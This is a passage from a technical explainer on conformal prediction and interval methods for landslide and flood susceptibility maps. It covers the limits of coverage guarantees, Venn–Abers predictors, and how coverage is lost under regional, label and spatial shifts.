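Ideally, a method would have at least 90% coverage at every place, whatever the region. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee this for numerical outcomes, and Vovk gave a version that includes classification. The result applies when no exact combination of features has a positive probability, as with continuous measurements of slope and elevation. Any method with the guarantee must include each label at least 90% of the time at almost every place, so with two labels its sets contain at least 1.8 labels on average. An analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and returning both labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

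Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that compares any region with a second one. The two are identical except that, in the second, a small share ε of draws produces a slope with exactly the features x, always with the label 1. A method with the guarantee must therefore include the label 1 at x at least 90% of the time in the second region. With probability at least 1 − nε, a sample of n labelled places from the second region contains none of the added slopes, and it then has the same distribution as a sample from the first. The method must therefore include the label 1 at x at least 90% − nε of the time in the first region. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, it must do so at least 90% of the time. The same argument works for the label 0.

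The first region in this proof can be as smooth and regular as one likes, so a method that protects against every conceivable region is uninformative even in an easy one. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) derived the same limit from classical results on the power of statistical tests in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied a compromise that requires 90% coverage in every group making up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. Ordinary conformal prediction achieves this at a nominal level of 1 − αδ, which is 99% when δ is a tenth. They proved that, for numerical outcomes, no method does substantially better than this kind of increase in the nominal level for everyone. On a susceptibility map, a 99% level would usually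 give many more cells both labels.

An analyst can get useful guarantees for groups defined in advance, such as mapped zones or the two classes, by setting a separate threshold for each. Each group then needs at least nine calibration places, and Vovk suggests avoiding groups of fewer than about 100. If all the map layers come in classes, each combination of features could be its own group, but five slope classes, ten rock types and six kinds of land cover already make 300 combinations, which would need at least 2,700 calibration places even if the places were spread evenly.

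Barber and colleagues also constructed intervals with guaranteed coverage in every sufficiently large neighbourhood of similar places. They proved that these intervals are close to the best of their kind, but only for cases where the number of features is small compared with the size of the calibration set. Other methods assume that the outcome's distribution changes smoothly with the features, and their coverage at each place approaches 90% as the data grow. That assumption may be reasonable within one type of terrain, but less so across a geological boundary.

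Analysts can also estimate local coverage without a guarantee. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes training a second classifier to predict, from a place's features, whether its prediction set will contain the outcome. If this classifier predicts better than a constant 90%, coverage is not 90% everywhere.

### The calibration set at hand

If the calibration set happens to contain unusually easy places, q will be too low and coverage will fall short across the map. The size of this effect has an exact distribution. For a given q, coverage is the share of all places whose nonconformity score is at most q. Suppose the analyst draws the calibration places independently and there are no ties. If we replace each nonconformity score by its percentile among all places, the n percentiles behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage is the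 k-th smallest of these, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ is the position that defines q. It therefore follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The mean is k/(n + 1). When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). The variance doesn't depend on the classifier or the region, so an analyst can calculate the spread before collecting any data. The table gives the spread at a 90% level for four calibration set sizes, including the 48 slope units that a fifth of the Briga inventory would provide and the 2,968 places in Sharma and Sharma.

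| Calibration places | Mean coverage | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Range for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 | 74% to 99% |
| 48 | 91.8% | 3.9 | 83% to 98% |
| 500 | 90.0% | 1.3 | 87% to 92% |
| 2,968 | 90.0% | 0.55 | 89% to 91% |

With 19 calibration places, coverage is below 90% for 42% of calibration sets, below 85% for 20% and below 80% for 8%. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu likewise warn in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) that a user who asks for 90% may get closer to 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. The lower tail of that distribution determines how often an analyst gets a calibration set with low coverage.

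An analyst who wants more certainty of reaching 90% coverage can set a higher nominal level. With 2,968 calibration places, a nominal level of about 91% gives at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. With 19 places, no level is high enough, because even using the largest of the 19 nonconformity scores as the threshold leaves a 14% (0.9¹⁹) chance of coverage below 90%. Meeting the 95% requirement takes at least 29 places.

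These figures depend on independent draws, which the marginal guarantee does not require. Cells sampled at random from a fixed map are independent draws, but landslides from an inventory compiled valley by valley probably are not. Fifty landslides from one storm track carry less information than fifty from across the region, so the true spread is likely to be wider than in the table.

### Every cell at once

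At a 90% level, about 100,000 outcomes on a map of a million cells should fall outside their sets, so 90% is not the probability that the whole map is right. The guarantee doesn't limit where these misses occur, so they could all be in the same few valleys.

The misses are not independent either, because every cell shares the same q. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of the number of new places whose sets contain the outcome. The chance that two new places both have their outcomes in their sets is

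k(k + 1) / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

With 19 calibration places, the probability that two new places both have their outcomes in their sets is 81.4%, barely more than the 81% for independent places. The relative difference grows with the number of places. For ten new places the probability is 42%, against 35% under independence, and for a hundred it is 2.4%, against less than 0.003%. The probabilities are higher than under independence because all the new places share one calibration set, which raises or lowers their coverage together.

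On a large map, the share of outcomes inside their prediction sets is therefore close to a single draw from the Beta distribution. A larger calibration set brings this share closer to 90%, but adding more map cells does not. Marques F. calculated that keeping the share within one percentage point of 90% requires 2,429 calibration places for a probability of 90%, 3,448 for 95% and 5,958 for 99%.

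## Intervals for the event probability itself

The 90% coverage of split conformal prediction applies to outcomes, not to event probabilities. An interval from 0.35 to 1 around a score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the chance of a landslide is between 35% and 100%, though a planner will probably read it that way. Suppose each slope has an event probability of 0.08 and a poor classifier scores them all at 0.01. The nonconformity score is 0.01 at the 92% of slopes where no landslide occurs, so q is 0.01 and every interval runs from 0 to 0.02. These intervals contain the outcome at 92% of the slopes but never contain the event probability.

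The planner's reading would need a different guarantee:

P(π(X) ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

C(X) is now an interval computed from n labelled places, and the inequality has to hold whatever region the places come from. This requirement is fairly lenient because it averages over places, as marginal coverage does, and allows the interval to miss π(x) at a tenth of them. Statisticians call such an interval a distribution-free confidence interval, and Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked how short one can be.

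### Why the interval must also contain the outcome

Barber proved that if the features are continuous, any confidence interval with this guarantee is also a prediction set, meaning that it contains the label, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

A comparison of two regions shows why. In the first, every slope has an event probability of 0.5. In the second, the features determine which slopes fail, but through an erratic rule that depends on, say, the ninth decimal place of the elevation. Half the slopes fail there too, with no visible pattern. No two sampled slopes have exactly the same features, so a sample from one region looks like a sample from the other. In the second region π(x) is always 0 or 1 and equals the label, so an interval that contains π(x) 90% of the time also contains the label 90% of the time. The method uses only the sample, so its intervals must contain the label equally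 often in the first region.

*Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) describes covering the expected outcome at a given place as no easier than predicting the outcome itself. This is surprising because an average is usually easier to estimate than a single case. As with coverage at every single place, the difficulty is that the guarantee must hold in every conceivable region.

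### The shortest possible length

Instead of fixing every outcome, the erratic rule could give each slope its own event probability, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a sample would still look as if every slope had a probability of 0.5. The interval would then have to contain a random number between 0 and 1 in 90% of cases. The chance of containing it equals the interval's average length, so that length must be at least 0.90, however large the sample.

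If every slope has an event probability of 0.3, the interval's minimum average length is the sum of two parts. Hidden probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 also average 0.3, so the interval must cover at least 90% of that range on average, a length of 0.54. For any value s above 0.6, the hidden rule could give a share 0.3/s of the slopes probability s and the rest probability zero. Even if all the permitted misses fell on the slopes with probability s, the interval would have to contain s at least 1 − s/3 of the time. Integrating this from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.29, so the average length must be at least 0.83.

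Barber's general formula for a constant event probability π of at most 0.5, and α below 0.5, is:

- average length ≥ 1 − α/(2π) if π is greater than α
- average length ≥ π/(2α) if π is at most α

For probabilities above 0.5, π is replaced by 1 − π. With 90% confidence, the minimum is 0.90 at π = 0.5, 0.83 at π = 0.3 and 0.25 at π = 0.05. The last value is the smallest, but it is five times the probability being estimated.

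When π(x) varies, a method can shorten its average interval by placing its misses where they save the most length. The minimum average length is zero only if π(x) is exactly 0 or 1 at 90% or more of places. In the invented region of 10,000 places described earlier, four in five places score 0.04 or 0.96. If every event probability there equalled the score, the average length would still be at least 0.31.

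Barber also constructed a method that comes close to the minimum when the classifier estimates π(x) well, so the bound is not overly pessimistic. But such an interval can give a planner very little information. Where π(x) is 0.5, the ideal version of the method returns the whole scale nine times in ten and an empty interval otherwise.

### Places that share the same features

The argument does not hold if several places have exactly the same features. If two slopes match on every feature and only one fails, the features do not determine the outcome, so π(x) is neither 0 nor 1 at those feature values. Categorical map layers, such as rock type and land cover, make such matches possible.

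*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows how the interval's length depends on n, the number of labelled places, and M, the number of feature combinations that account for most of the places. The length can shrink towards zero if M is much smaller than n², but not if M is much larger. When it can shrink, the shortest possible length is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), so four times as many labelled places halve it. This is possible even when M exceeds n, because some combinations will still appear twice in the sample. Knowing the features of every cell, as a mapmaker does, does not change the limit, which comes entirely from uncertainty about the outcomes.

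The method starts with any model of the event probability. For each combination of predictor values that occurs at least twice, it compares the observed event rate with the model's prediction and subtracts the difference expected from chance. It then combines these results into an upper bound on the model's average error, which sets the width of the interval around every prediction.

The constants in this proportionality are large. With 3,000 labelled places and the 300 combinations of slope class, rock type and land cover mentioned earlier, their formula at a 90% level gives an interval from 0 to 1 for every cell, even if the model is perfect. The result shows that short intervals are possible in principle, but an ordinary inventory is too small for this method to produce them.

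Using classes also changes what π(x) means. If one slope class runs from 25 to 35 degrees, π(x) is the average event probability for all slopes in that range with the same rock and land cover. A planner who wants the probability for a 34-degree slope gets this average instead.

### The event rate in a group of places

That kind of answer allows a much simpler method. The analyst divides the places into groups, counts the events among the calibration places in each group, and puts a confidence interval around the event rate. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas formed the groups by score in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) and proved that such intervals need no assumption about how π(x) varies.

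Take a group of 200 calibration places with scores from 0.65 to 0.75, of which 140 had an event. The observed rate is 0.70. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent outcomes between 0 and 1, gives a half-width of

√(ln(2/α) / (2N)) = √(ln 20 / 400) = 0.087

The 90% interval is therefore 0.61 to 0.79. The exact binomial interval, which uses the fact that each outcome is 0 or 1, is narrower at 0.64 to 0.75. For the intervals of ten groups to all be correct with 90% confidence, an analyst can give each group a 99% interval, which widens the binomial interval to 0.61 to 0.78. Gupta and colleagues use a different inequality that adapts to the variance of the outcomes. For ten groups, it gives a half-width of about 0.20 in this example, so the binomial interval is the better choice in practice.

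The calculation requires independent draws and groups chosen without looking at the labels being counted. Landslides from one storm track may not be independent. If 200 clustered places carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, the binomial interval should be about 0.58 to 0.81. To meet the second condition, Gupta and colleagues set aside a small part of the calibration data for choosing the score boundaries. They put roughly equal numbers of places in each group, because equal steps in the score could leave some groups almost empty.

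The interval also depends on how non-event places were sampled. Suppose half the places in the inventory had an event, but only 2% of cells in the region did. If the analyst sampled randomly within each group, a 70% event rate in the inventory corresponds to about 5% in the region, and the interval from 0.64 to 0.75 becomes roughly 0.04 to 0.06. An analyst who doesn't know the regional share of events can't make this conversion and should describe the interval as applying to the inventory.

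Groups can also be defined by features other than the score, such as slope or rock type. The two cells from the earlier example both score 0.7, but one is on a common type of slope and the other on a rare rock type. If 140 of 200 held-out slopes of the common type failed, the interval for that type is 0.64 to 0.75. If the rare rock has only four held-out slopes and three failed, its interval is 0.25 to 0.99. From the wider interval, the planner can see that the cell on rare rock needs a geologist. Both intervals are for the average event probability in a group, and a cell's own probability may differ from that average.

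### Confidence intervals and calibrated scores

Gupta and colleagues also showed that confidence intervals for event rates and calibrated scores are almost interchangeable. If, for at least 90% of places, the score is within 0.05 of the event rate among places with the same score, then the score plus or minus 0.05 is a 90% confidence interval for that rate. Conversely, the midpoints of 90% confidence intervals can serve as a new score, which will be within half the largest interval width of the event rate for at least 90% of places.

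Barber's difficulty arises again if the score is continuous and each exact value forms its own group. Gupta and colleagues proved that a distribution-free interval for the event rate at each score must then also contain the label. For some regions, the interval's average width is at least 0.5 − α, which is 0.40 at a 90% level, regardless of the amount of data.

This limits what analysts can guarantee when they adjust scores to match observed frequencies, as MAPIE's developers recommend for two-class problems. Platt scaling, a common choice, fits an S-shaped curve that converts each score into a probability. Different scores stay different after the conversion, so the number of groups stays the same. Platt scaling can still work well when the curve has roughly the right shape, but no amount of data guarantees that it will be accurate in every region. Replacing each score with the event rate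 of its group does provide that guarantee, but the resulting map has only as many distinct values as there are groups.

### Venn–Abers predictors

The number of groups is hard to choose because few groups make the map coarse and many leave little data in each. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduced a method that uses isotonic regression to choose the groups from the data and returns two probabilities for each place. "Abers" comes from the initials of the statisticians who introduced isotonic regression.

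Isotonic regression converts scores into event rates that never fall as the score rises. It sorts the calibration places by score and starts with each place as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher event rate than the next group up, it merges the two, and it continues until the rates are in order. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, gave a fast version for a classifier trained once, with a separate calibration set:

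1. Add the new place to the calibration set with the label 0, run isotonic regression, and call the event rate of its group p₀.
2. Replace the label with 1, run isotonic regression again, and call the new event rate p₁.

Suppose ten calibration places, in order of score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the new place falls between the sixth and seventh. If its label is 0, it is in a group with an event rate of one third. If its label is 1, it joins its two neighbours in a group with an event rate of two thirds. The pair is therefore 0.33 and 0.67. The gap is wide because one more label makes a large difference among so few places.

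The pair depends only on the cell's score, so the software can compute all possible pairs in advance and look up each cell's pair. This avoids doing two million runs for a map of a million cells.

#### What the guarantee covers

Vovk and Petej proved that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, meaning it matches observed frequencies exactly. It is p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it does not, so nobody knows which one is calibrated until the outcome is known. The proof resembles the one for conformal prediction. Once the new place has its true label, it is one of n + 1 places in random order, and its group's event rate is by definition the share of events in that group. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets as well as places, and it requires independent draws from the same region.

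This guarantee is much weaker than one that the interval contains π(x). Vovk and Petej give the example of a predictor that ignores the features. With 300 events among 1,000 labelled places, it would return 300/1,001 and 301/1,001 for every cell on the map. The pair satisfies the guarantee and is extremely narrow, but it gives no information specific to any cell.

The pair is not a confidence interval for a group's event rate either. In a fixed group with 140 events among 200 places, adding one more place gives the pair 140/201 and 141/201, or 0.697 and 0.701. The binomial interval for the same group is 0.64 to 0.75, more than 20 times as wide. Gupta and colleagues explain that the gap between the two probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while uncertainty about the event rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

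*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) describes the Venn–Abers interval as "guaranteed to contain the true probability" for independent data, but the theorem does not show this. A mapmaker who printed the pair as an interval for π(x) would claim far more certainty than the data support.

#### Uses on a map

Venn–Abers predictors are more useful for improving the scores. Manokhin and Grønhaug tested 21 types of classifier on a collection of two-class datasets. They merged each Venn–Abers pair into a single probability and measured log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Venn–Abers reduced log-loss by 14.2% on average, compared with 13.7% for beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, and 9.8% for Platt scaling itself. But it helped in only 63% of cases, and strong classifiers such as CatBoost seldom benefited. Where performance fell,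 holding out data for calibration may be part of the cause.

The formula p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) merges the pair into one probability, slightly closer to 0.5 than the midpoint. For example, a pair of 0.8 and 1 becomes 0.83 instead of 0.9. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives another formula with a similar effect, which produces 0.82 for the same pair. Merging loses the guarantee, although Vovk and colleagues found the merged probabilities more accurate than those from existing methods in their experiments.

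The gap between p₀ and p₁ is still useful as a warning. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, interpret it as uncertainty in the calibration step, which shrinks as the calibration set grows. They also extended the method so that the calibrated prediction's errors average to zero within each of several chosen groups, which could be zones on a map. The extension needs more data as the number of groups grows. In their tests on numerical outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, the average width was 0.009 for a dataset with 4,354 examples and 18 features, but 0.67 for one with 797 examples and 101 features.

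*Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* extends the approach to outcomes without fixed limits, which might include landslide volume. Petej and Vovk found smaller accuracy gains than they had hoped for, and none on small datasets. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a study of driver behaviour, uses the pair as a signal of uncertainty but acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly apply to its data. The same limitation would apply to mapmakers' clustered inventories.

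### Bayesian and bootstrap intervals

An interval for π(x) at a single place can be short if the analyst assumes that the event probability doesn't vary erratically, usually by assuming that similar places have similar probabilities. Barber lists how quickly a model's error can shrink under several versions of this assumption. With ten features, halving the error takes about four times as much data if a simple formula such as logistic regression is correct. It takes about 128 times as much if the event probability is merely a smooth function of the features, and about 4,096 times as much if the function may also have kinks. These numbers are smaller when features vary together, because the data then have fewer effective dimensions.

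In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst expresses assumptions as a prior, a distribution over the event probability chosen before seeing the data. In the rare rock type, three of four slopes failed. Suppose the analyst expects this rock to resemble others, which fail 30% of the time, and gives that expectation the weight of 20 observed slopes. The 90% interval for its failure rate is then 0.22 to 0.54, less than half as long as the binomial interval of 0.25 to 0.99. If the rock is a weak clay that actually fails 75% of the time, the shorter interval excludes the true rate because four slopes are too few to outweigh the prior.

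A bootstrap's assumptions are less visible. The analyst retrains the model on resampled data and takes, for example, the middle 90% of each cell's scores as the interval. This interval contains π(x) about 90% of the time only if the scores are centred close to π(x) and the resampling reproduces their real variation. A classifier that smooths over a geological boundary will do so in nearly every resample, so the intervals will be narrow and wrong on both sides of the boundary. Barber cites a bootstrap method by Peter Hall and Joel Horowitz that aims to cover a smooth curve at most points instead of all of them, which is a more realistic goal for a map.

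The argument for such assumptions is that the distribution-free guarantee also covers regions that no geologist would consider plausible. Two neighbouring slopes of 34.9 and 35.1 degrees, on the same rock and under the same rainfall, should have nearly the same chance of failing. Without this assumption, the intervals are like Barber's, which are too long to use. However, it is difficult to decide how smooth π(x) is. Lee and Barber note that analysts can achieve the best interval length when they know the degree of smoothness, but not when they have to learn it from the same data. Analysts therefore have to choose it from their knowledge of the terrain, and they should state their choice on the map.

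Held-out data provide a partial check on Bayesian intervals. If the intervals in a group of cells all lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and 70% of the held-out places in the group had an event, the model is wrong. Agreement between the intervals and the observed rate is weaker evidence that the model is right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. Group rates are safer near geological boundaries or where the inventory is sparse.

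### Choosing an interval

The choice depends on whether the planner needs to know about an outcome, a group of places or a single place.

| Question | Suitable method | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Will this slope fail? | Conformal prediction set | Exchangeable calibration and test places |
| How often do slopes of this kind fail? | Binomial interval for the group's event rate | Independent draws, groups fixed in advance, known sampling of non-event places |
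| Which probability should the map show for this score? | Event rate of the score group, or a merged Venn–Abers pair | Independent draws from the mapped region; no guarantee after merging |
| How much does the score depend on the training sample? | Bootstrap spread | Resampling that reflects how the inventory arose |
| What is the event probability at this slope? | Bayesian or bootstrap interval | A defensible assumption about how π(x) varies, and a model that fits it |

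If nobody can defend the assumption in the last row, the analyst should give the planner the group's event rate instead and name the group in the map legend.

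## How coverage is lost when the target region differs

Suppose an analyst calibrates a landslide map with places that are 80% lowland and 20% highland. The prediction sets miss the outcome at 5% of the lowland places and 30% of the highland ones. The overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, so coverage is the intended 90%. The analyst then applies the same classifier and the same threshold q to a target region that is 20% lowland and 80% highland. Nothing has changed within either kind of terrain, but the overall miss rate is now 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%, so coverage falls to 75%.

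Coverage can also rise. It would be 95% in a target region with no highland, and the intervals would be wider than a 90% level requires. Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, found both gains and losses in coverage when they predicted fine-particle air pollution in one US state at a time from the rest of the country, using a conformal method that adjusts for spatial correlation. At a nominal 90%, coverage averaged 97.9% in the seven states with the smallest errors relative to the calibration errors, and 74.4% in the six with the largest.

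The map may show no sign of the change. Suppose a lowland cell and a highland cell both score 0.1, and q is 0.35. Both get an interval from 0 to 0.45 and the prediction set {0}. If landslides occur at 5% of such lowland cells and 30% of such highland cells, and the average across the calibration mix is 10%, the score is exactly right for that mix. In the target region, where a larger share of these cells are highland, 25% have a landslide, but their scores and intervals are unchanged. A better classifier would score the highland cells higher, and the rise in the average score would give some warning. The interval widths would give no further warning because they follow from q and the score.

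### A different mix of places

If the kind of terrain is among the classifier's features, the example is a covariate shift. Places with the same features then have the same chance of a miss in both regions, and the average miss rate can change only because the mix of places changes. Overall coverage would stay at 90% if it were 90% at every place, but no useful method can guarantee that. Coverage falls when places with high miss rates become, on balance, more common.

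If the features don't include the kind of terrain, the same move between regions is a concept shift. Coverage still falls by 15 percentage points, but analysts could no longer identify the cause from the features.

In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues measured how a pure covariate shift affects coverage, using 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. They then drew a second test set from that half, favouring low values of one feature and high values of another. The relation between features and noise stayed the same because they only resampled existing measurements. Ordinary split conformal prediction at a nominal 90% covered an average of 90.2% of the first test set and 82.2% of the second. Within a trial, these intervals all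 had the same width in both test sets. Reweighting the calibration data restored the coverage lost under the shift.

Later experiments used shifts between existing groups. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) mixed 26 domains in random proportions, and ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its nominal level in some of the mixtures. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) classified the function of sites in satellite images and calibrated on one world region at a time. Some calibrations gave more than 90% coverage overall but less than 90% in at least one region. Coverage in the worst region was lower after calibrating on Europe or the Americas, which had plenty of data, than after calibrating on regions with little data, which produced larger sets. Adding calibration data from one region makes the threshold more precise for that region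 but doesn't adjust it for a different target region.

Regions seldom differ only in their mix of features. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) predicted how much the Democratic vote in each US county changed between 2016 and 2020. They treated the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone as labelled data and the other 1,957 as the target. Ordinary conformal prediction with a linear model covered 74.3% of the target counties at a nominal 90%. Counties further west differ in income, age and ethnicity, and voters with the same characteristics may also have behaved differently there, so the loss probably comes from both covariate shift and concept shift.

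### A different share of events

Susceptibility mapping often creates a label shift by design, because analysts sample events far more heavily than non-events. Sharma and Sharma used five non-flood points for every flood point in Himachal Pradesh. Suppose that in the landscape as a whole there is one event cell for every 99 others. If event places have the same features in the sample as in the landscape, and non-event places do too, Bayes' rule gives a simple correction:

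odds in the landscape = odds in the sample × (landscape ratio ÷ sample ratio)

A score p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a score of 0.5 has odds of 1. Multiplying these odds by (1/99) ÷ (1/5), where each ratio is the number of events per non-event, gives odds of 5/99, which is a probability of 5/104, or 4.8%.

| Score from the sample | Event probability in the landscape |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6% |
| 0.50 | 4.8% |
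| 0.70 | 10.5% |
| 0.90 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 49% |

A cell therefore needs a score above 0.95 before an event is more likely than not. The correction keeps the cells in the same order, so the problem does not show in the AUC. The correction assumes that the scores match observed frequencies in the sample. Class weights, a common training option, break that assumption. In three of their classifiers, Sharma and Sharma gave the flood points as much total weight as the non-flood points. Scores from such a classifier behave as if half the sample were events, so a score of 0.5 would correspond to 1% in this landscape.

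The landscape ratio is often the hardest number to find. *Occupancy Modelling of Biased Landslide Inventories* (2026) simulated inventories that were missing some landslides, and standard models underestimated the overall landslide rate by a median factor of three to four. If an inventory recorded only a third of the events in the example above, the analyst would use a ratio of 1 to 299 and convert a score of 0.5 to 1.6% instead of 4.8%. Dividing the predictions by the share of landslides recorded removed most of the bias in the median, but the estimate of that share was based on as few as 15 landslide cells.

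A single correction for the whole map may not be enough. In *A Basin-Aware Global Framework for Computationally Efficient Surface Water Inundation Prediction*, Tashie, Gerg and colleagues (2026) kept every water pixel for training and discarded some dry ones, since water usually covers less than 5% of a scene. The share they discarded varied between watersheds, so scores from a model trained on such a sample would need a separate correction in each watershed.

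#### What the 90% then refers to

The share of events affects coverage as well as the scores. Suppose the sets contain the outcome at 60% of event places and 96% of non-event places. In a sample with one event per five non-events, coverage is (60% + 5 × 96%)/6 = 90%. If 1% of cells in the landscape are events, coverage for a random cell is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 96% = 95.6%. Coverage can instead be lower in the landscape than in the sample if the classifier raises many false alarms. If the sample has equal numbers of each class, with coverage of 97% at event places and 83% at non-event places, its average is again 90%, but coverage for a random cell is only about 83%. In both cases, the 90% applies to places sampled in the same way as the inventory, and a map legend should include that qualification.

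Conformal prediction can lose coverage when class shares change, even if the classifier is accurate. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated three classes and used the best possible classifier for the calibration data. When they changed the class shares from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction fell below its nominal level. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* reports the same problem for a two-class tumour detector with 97.6% accuracy. Coverage held on test images from the clinics that supplied the training data, but not after the researchers resampled those images to change the share of tumours.

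These calculations assume a pure label shift, but the way analysts choose non-event places often violates this assumption. Sharma and Sharma kept their non-flood points at least a kilometre from any flood point. *Synergising Local Geo-Environmental Characteristics with Spatial Context for Enhancing Landslide Susceptibility Mapping* drew all 5,332 of its non-landslide points from zones that a simpler model had rated as very low in susceptibility. This reduces the risk of labelling an unstable slope as stable, but it also keeps the non-event cells that are hardest to classify, such as steep slopes that have not failed, out of the calibration set.

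Suppose the 96% coverage in the first example applies only to such safe cells, and a third of the landscape's non-event cells are harder ones with 70% coverage. Coverage for a random cell is then about 87% instead of 95.6%. The sampling-ratio correction cannot detect this, because the calibration set has no hard non-event cells that could be used to estimate the 70%.

### A different physical cause

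Himachal Pradesh has two kinds of flood. In the southern foothills, floods occur when intense monsoon rain runs off saturated soil. The high valleys of the Trans-Himalayan zone receive less than 500 millimetres of precipitation a year, mostly as snow. Floods there come mainly from melting snow and from glacial lakes that burst their dams. Sharma and Sharma used twelve features, including elevation, slope, mean annual rainfall and distance to the nearest river, but none of them describes glacial lakes.

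A classifier trained mostly on rain-fed floods will give a dry riverside cell a low score, say 0.1, and the prediction set {0}, meaning no flood. If the score is right for rain-fed valleys, the set contains the outcome at 90% of such cells. If cells with the same features below an unstable glacial lake flood with probability 0.4, coverage among them is 60%. Reweighting the rain-fed cells would not help, because none of them flooded or stayed dry because of a glacial lake. The relation between features and flooding can also change over time within one valley. Sharma and Sharma cite a 75% increase in the area of glacial lakes in the Chenab basin between 1990 and 2022.

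Their results are consistent with this but do not isolate it. When they held out a mostly Trans-Himalayan block, the models that treat each pixel separately had an AUC of about 0.72 to 0.73, compared with an average of 0.87 to 0.88 over all five blocks. However, AUC does not measure coverage, and the high valleys also differ in their mix of features.

The same study calibrated on places from 2018 to 2022, and its nominal 90% sets contained 82.9% of the outcomes in 2023, a year of exceptional floods. A change in where or why floods occurred is a more likely cause than errors in the satellite-derived flood labels, which Sharma and Sharma suggest are responsible. If such errors were equally common in the calibration data, they would raise q and leave coverage at 90%. A change in the share of events cannot explain the loss either, because the test set had the same ratio of five non-flood points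 to one flood point.

Coverage was 96.3% in the lowest susceptibility class and between 45% and 61% in the other three. Some of this difference would occur without any shift, because coverage tends to be lower at intermediate scores.

#### Moving a model between basins

Tashie and colleagues trained a separate model of surface water in each of eight basins, from Togo to Pakistan, and applied each model to the other seven. In 53 of the 56 transfers, the imported model did significantly worse than the local one. The basins in Togo, the United Kingdom and Greece had flash floods from rain, four others had river floods, and the one in Uganda flooded along the shore of Lake Victoria. The most important features also differed between basins. Height above the nearest drainage channel was among the top five only in Pakistan, Togo and Ukraine.

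The experiment measured classification accuracy, not conformal coverage. A threshold from the home basin would probably have been too low in most of the 53 cases, because errors were larger in the new basin. It is unclear how much of the loss was concept shift, because the basins also differed in terrain and in their share of water, and the share of water directly affects the accuracy measure.

A model that ranks locations well in a new zone can still make large errors there. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (Mundayatt, Anil and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training flood and landslide models in Kerala and Nepal. One used data from neighbouring areas regardless of ecological zone, and the other used data from a single zone. Training across zones raised the AUC for floods in Nepal from 0.728 to 0.886, but the single-zone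 models had lower Brier scores for both hazards there. The Brier score is the average squared distance between score and label, and that distance is the nonconformity score used here. An analyst who chose the model with the higher AUC could therefore get larger nonconformity scores.

### Neighbouring places

Nearby places have similar soil and weather, so the classifier tends to make similar errors in them. With random sampling from one region, coverage still averages 90%, but the coverage from any one calibration set becomes less reliable.

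Sen and Saha simulated ordinary split conformal prediction with 166 calibration points and nine patterns of spatial correlation. Average coverage stayed between 89.9% and 91.3% in all nine, but the interval width varied up to 2.5 times as much as it would have with independent data. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so in the worst case the 166 points carried about as much information as 26 independent ones.

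A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate for an inventory. If n calibration places form clusters of m places each, and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same cluster, the equivalent number of independent places is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 500 places in 25 clusters of 20, a within-cluster correlation of 0.3 gives an effective sample size of 75. The standard deviation of coverage is then about 3.4 percentage points instead of 1.3, and a map with 85% coverage would not be unusual.

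Average coverage itself can fall when all the calibration places come from one cluster and the target lies in another. Suppose a set of valleys are alike on average, but local conditions make every error within a valley equally large. An analyst who calibrates in one valley gets a q equal to that valley's error. The error in a second valley is as likely to be above q as below it, so average coverage is 50%. Real valleys are less extreme, but Sen and Saha found the same kind of loss in a simulation with two distant clusters. The errors had the same distribution in both clusters, so an analyst could not have predicted the loss by comparing typical errors.

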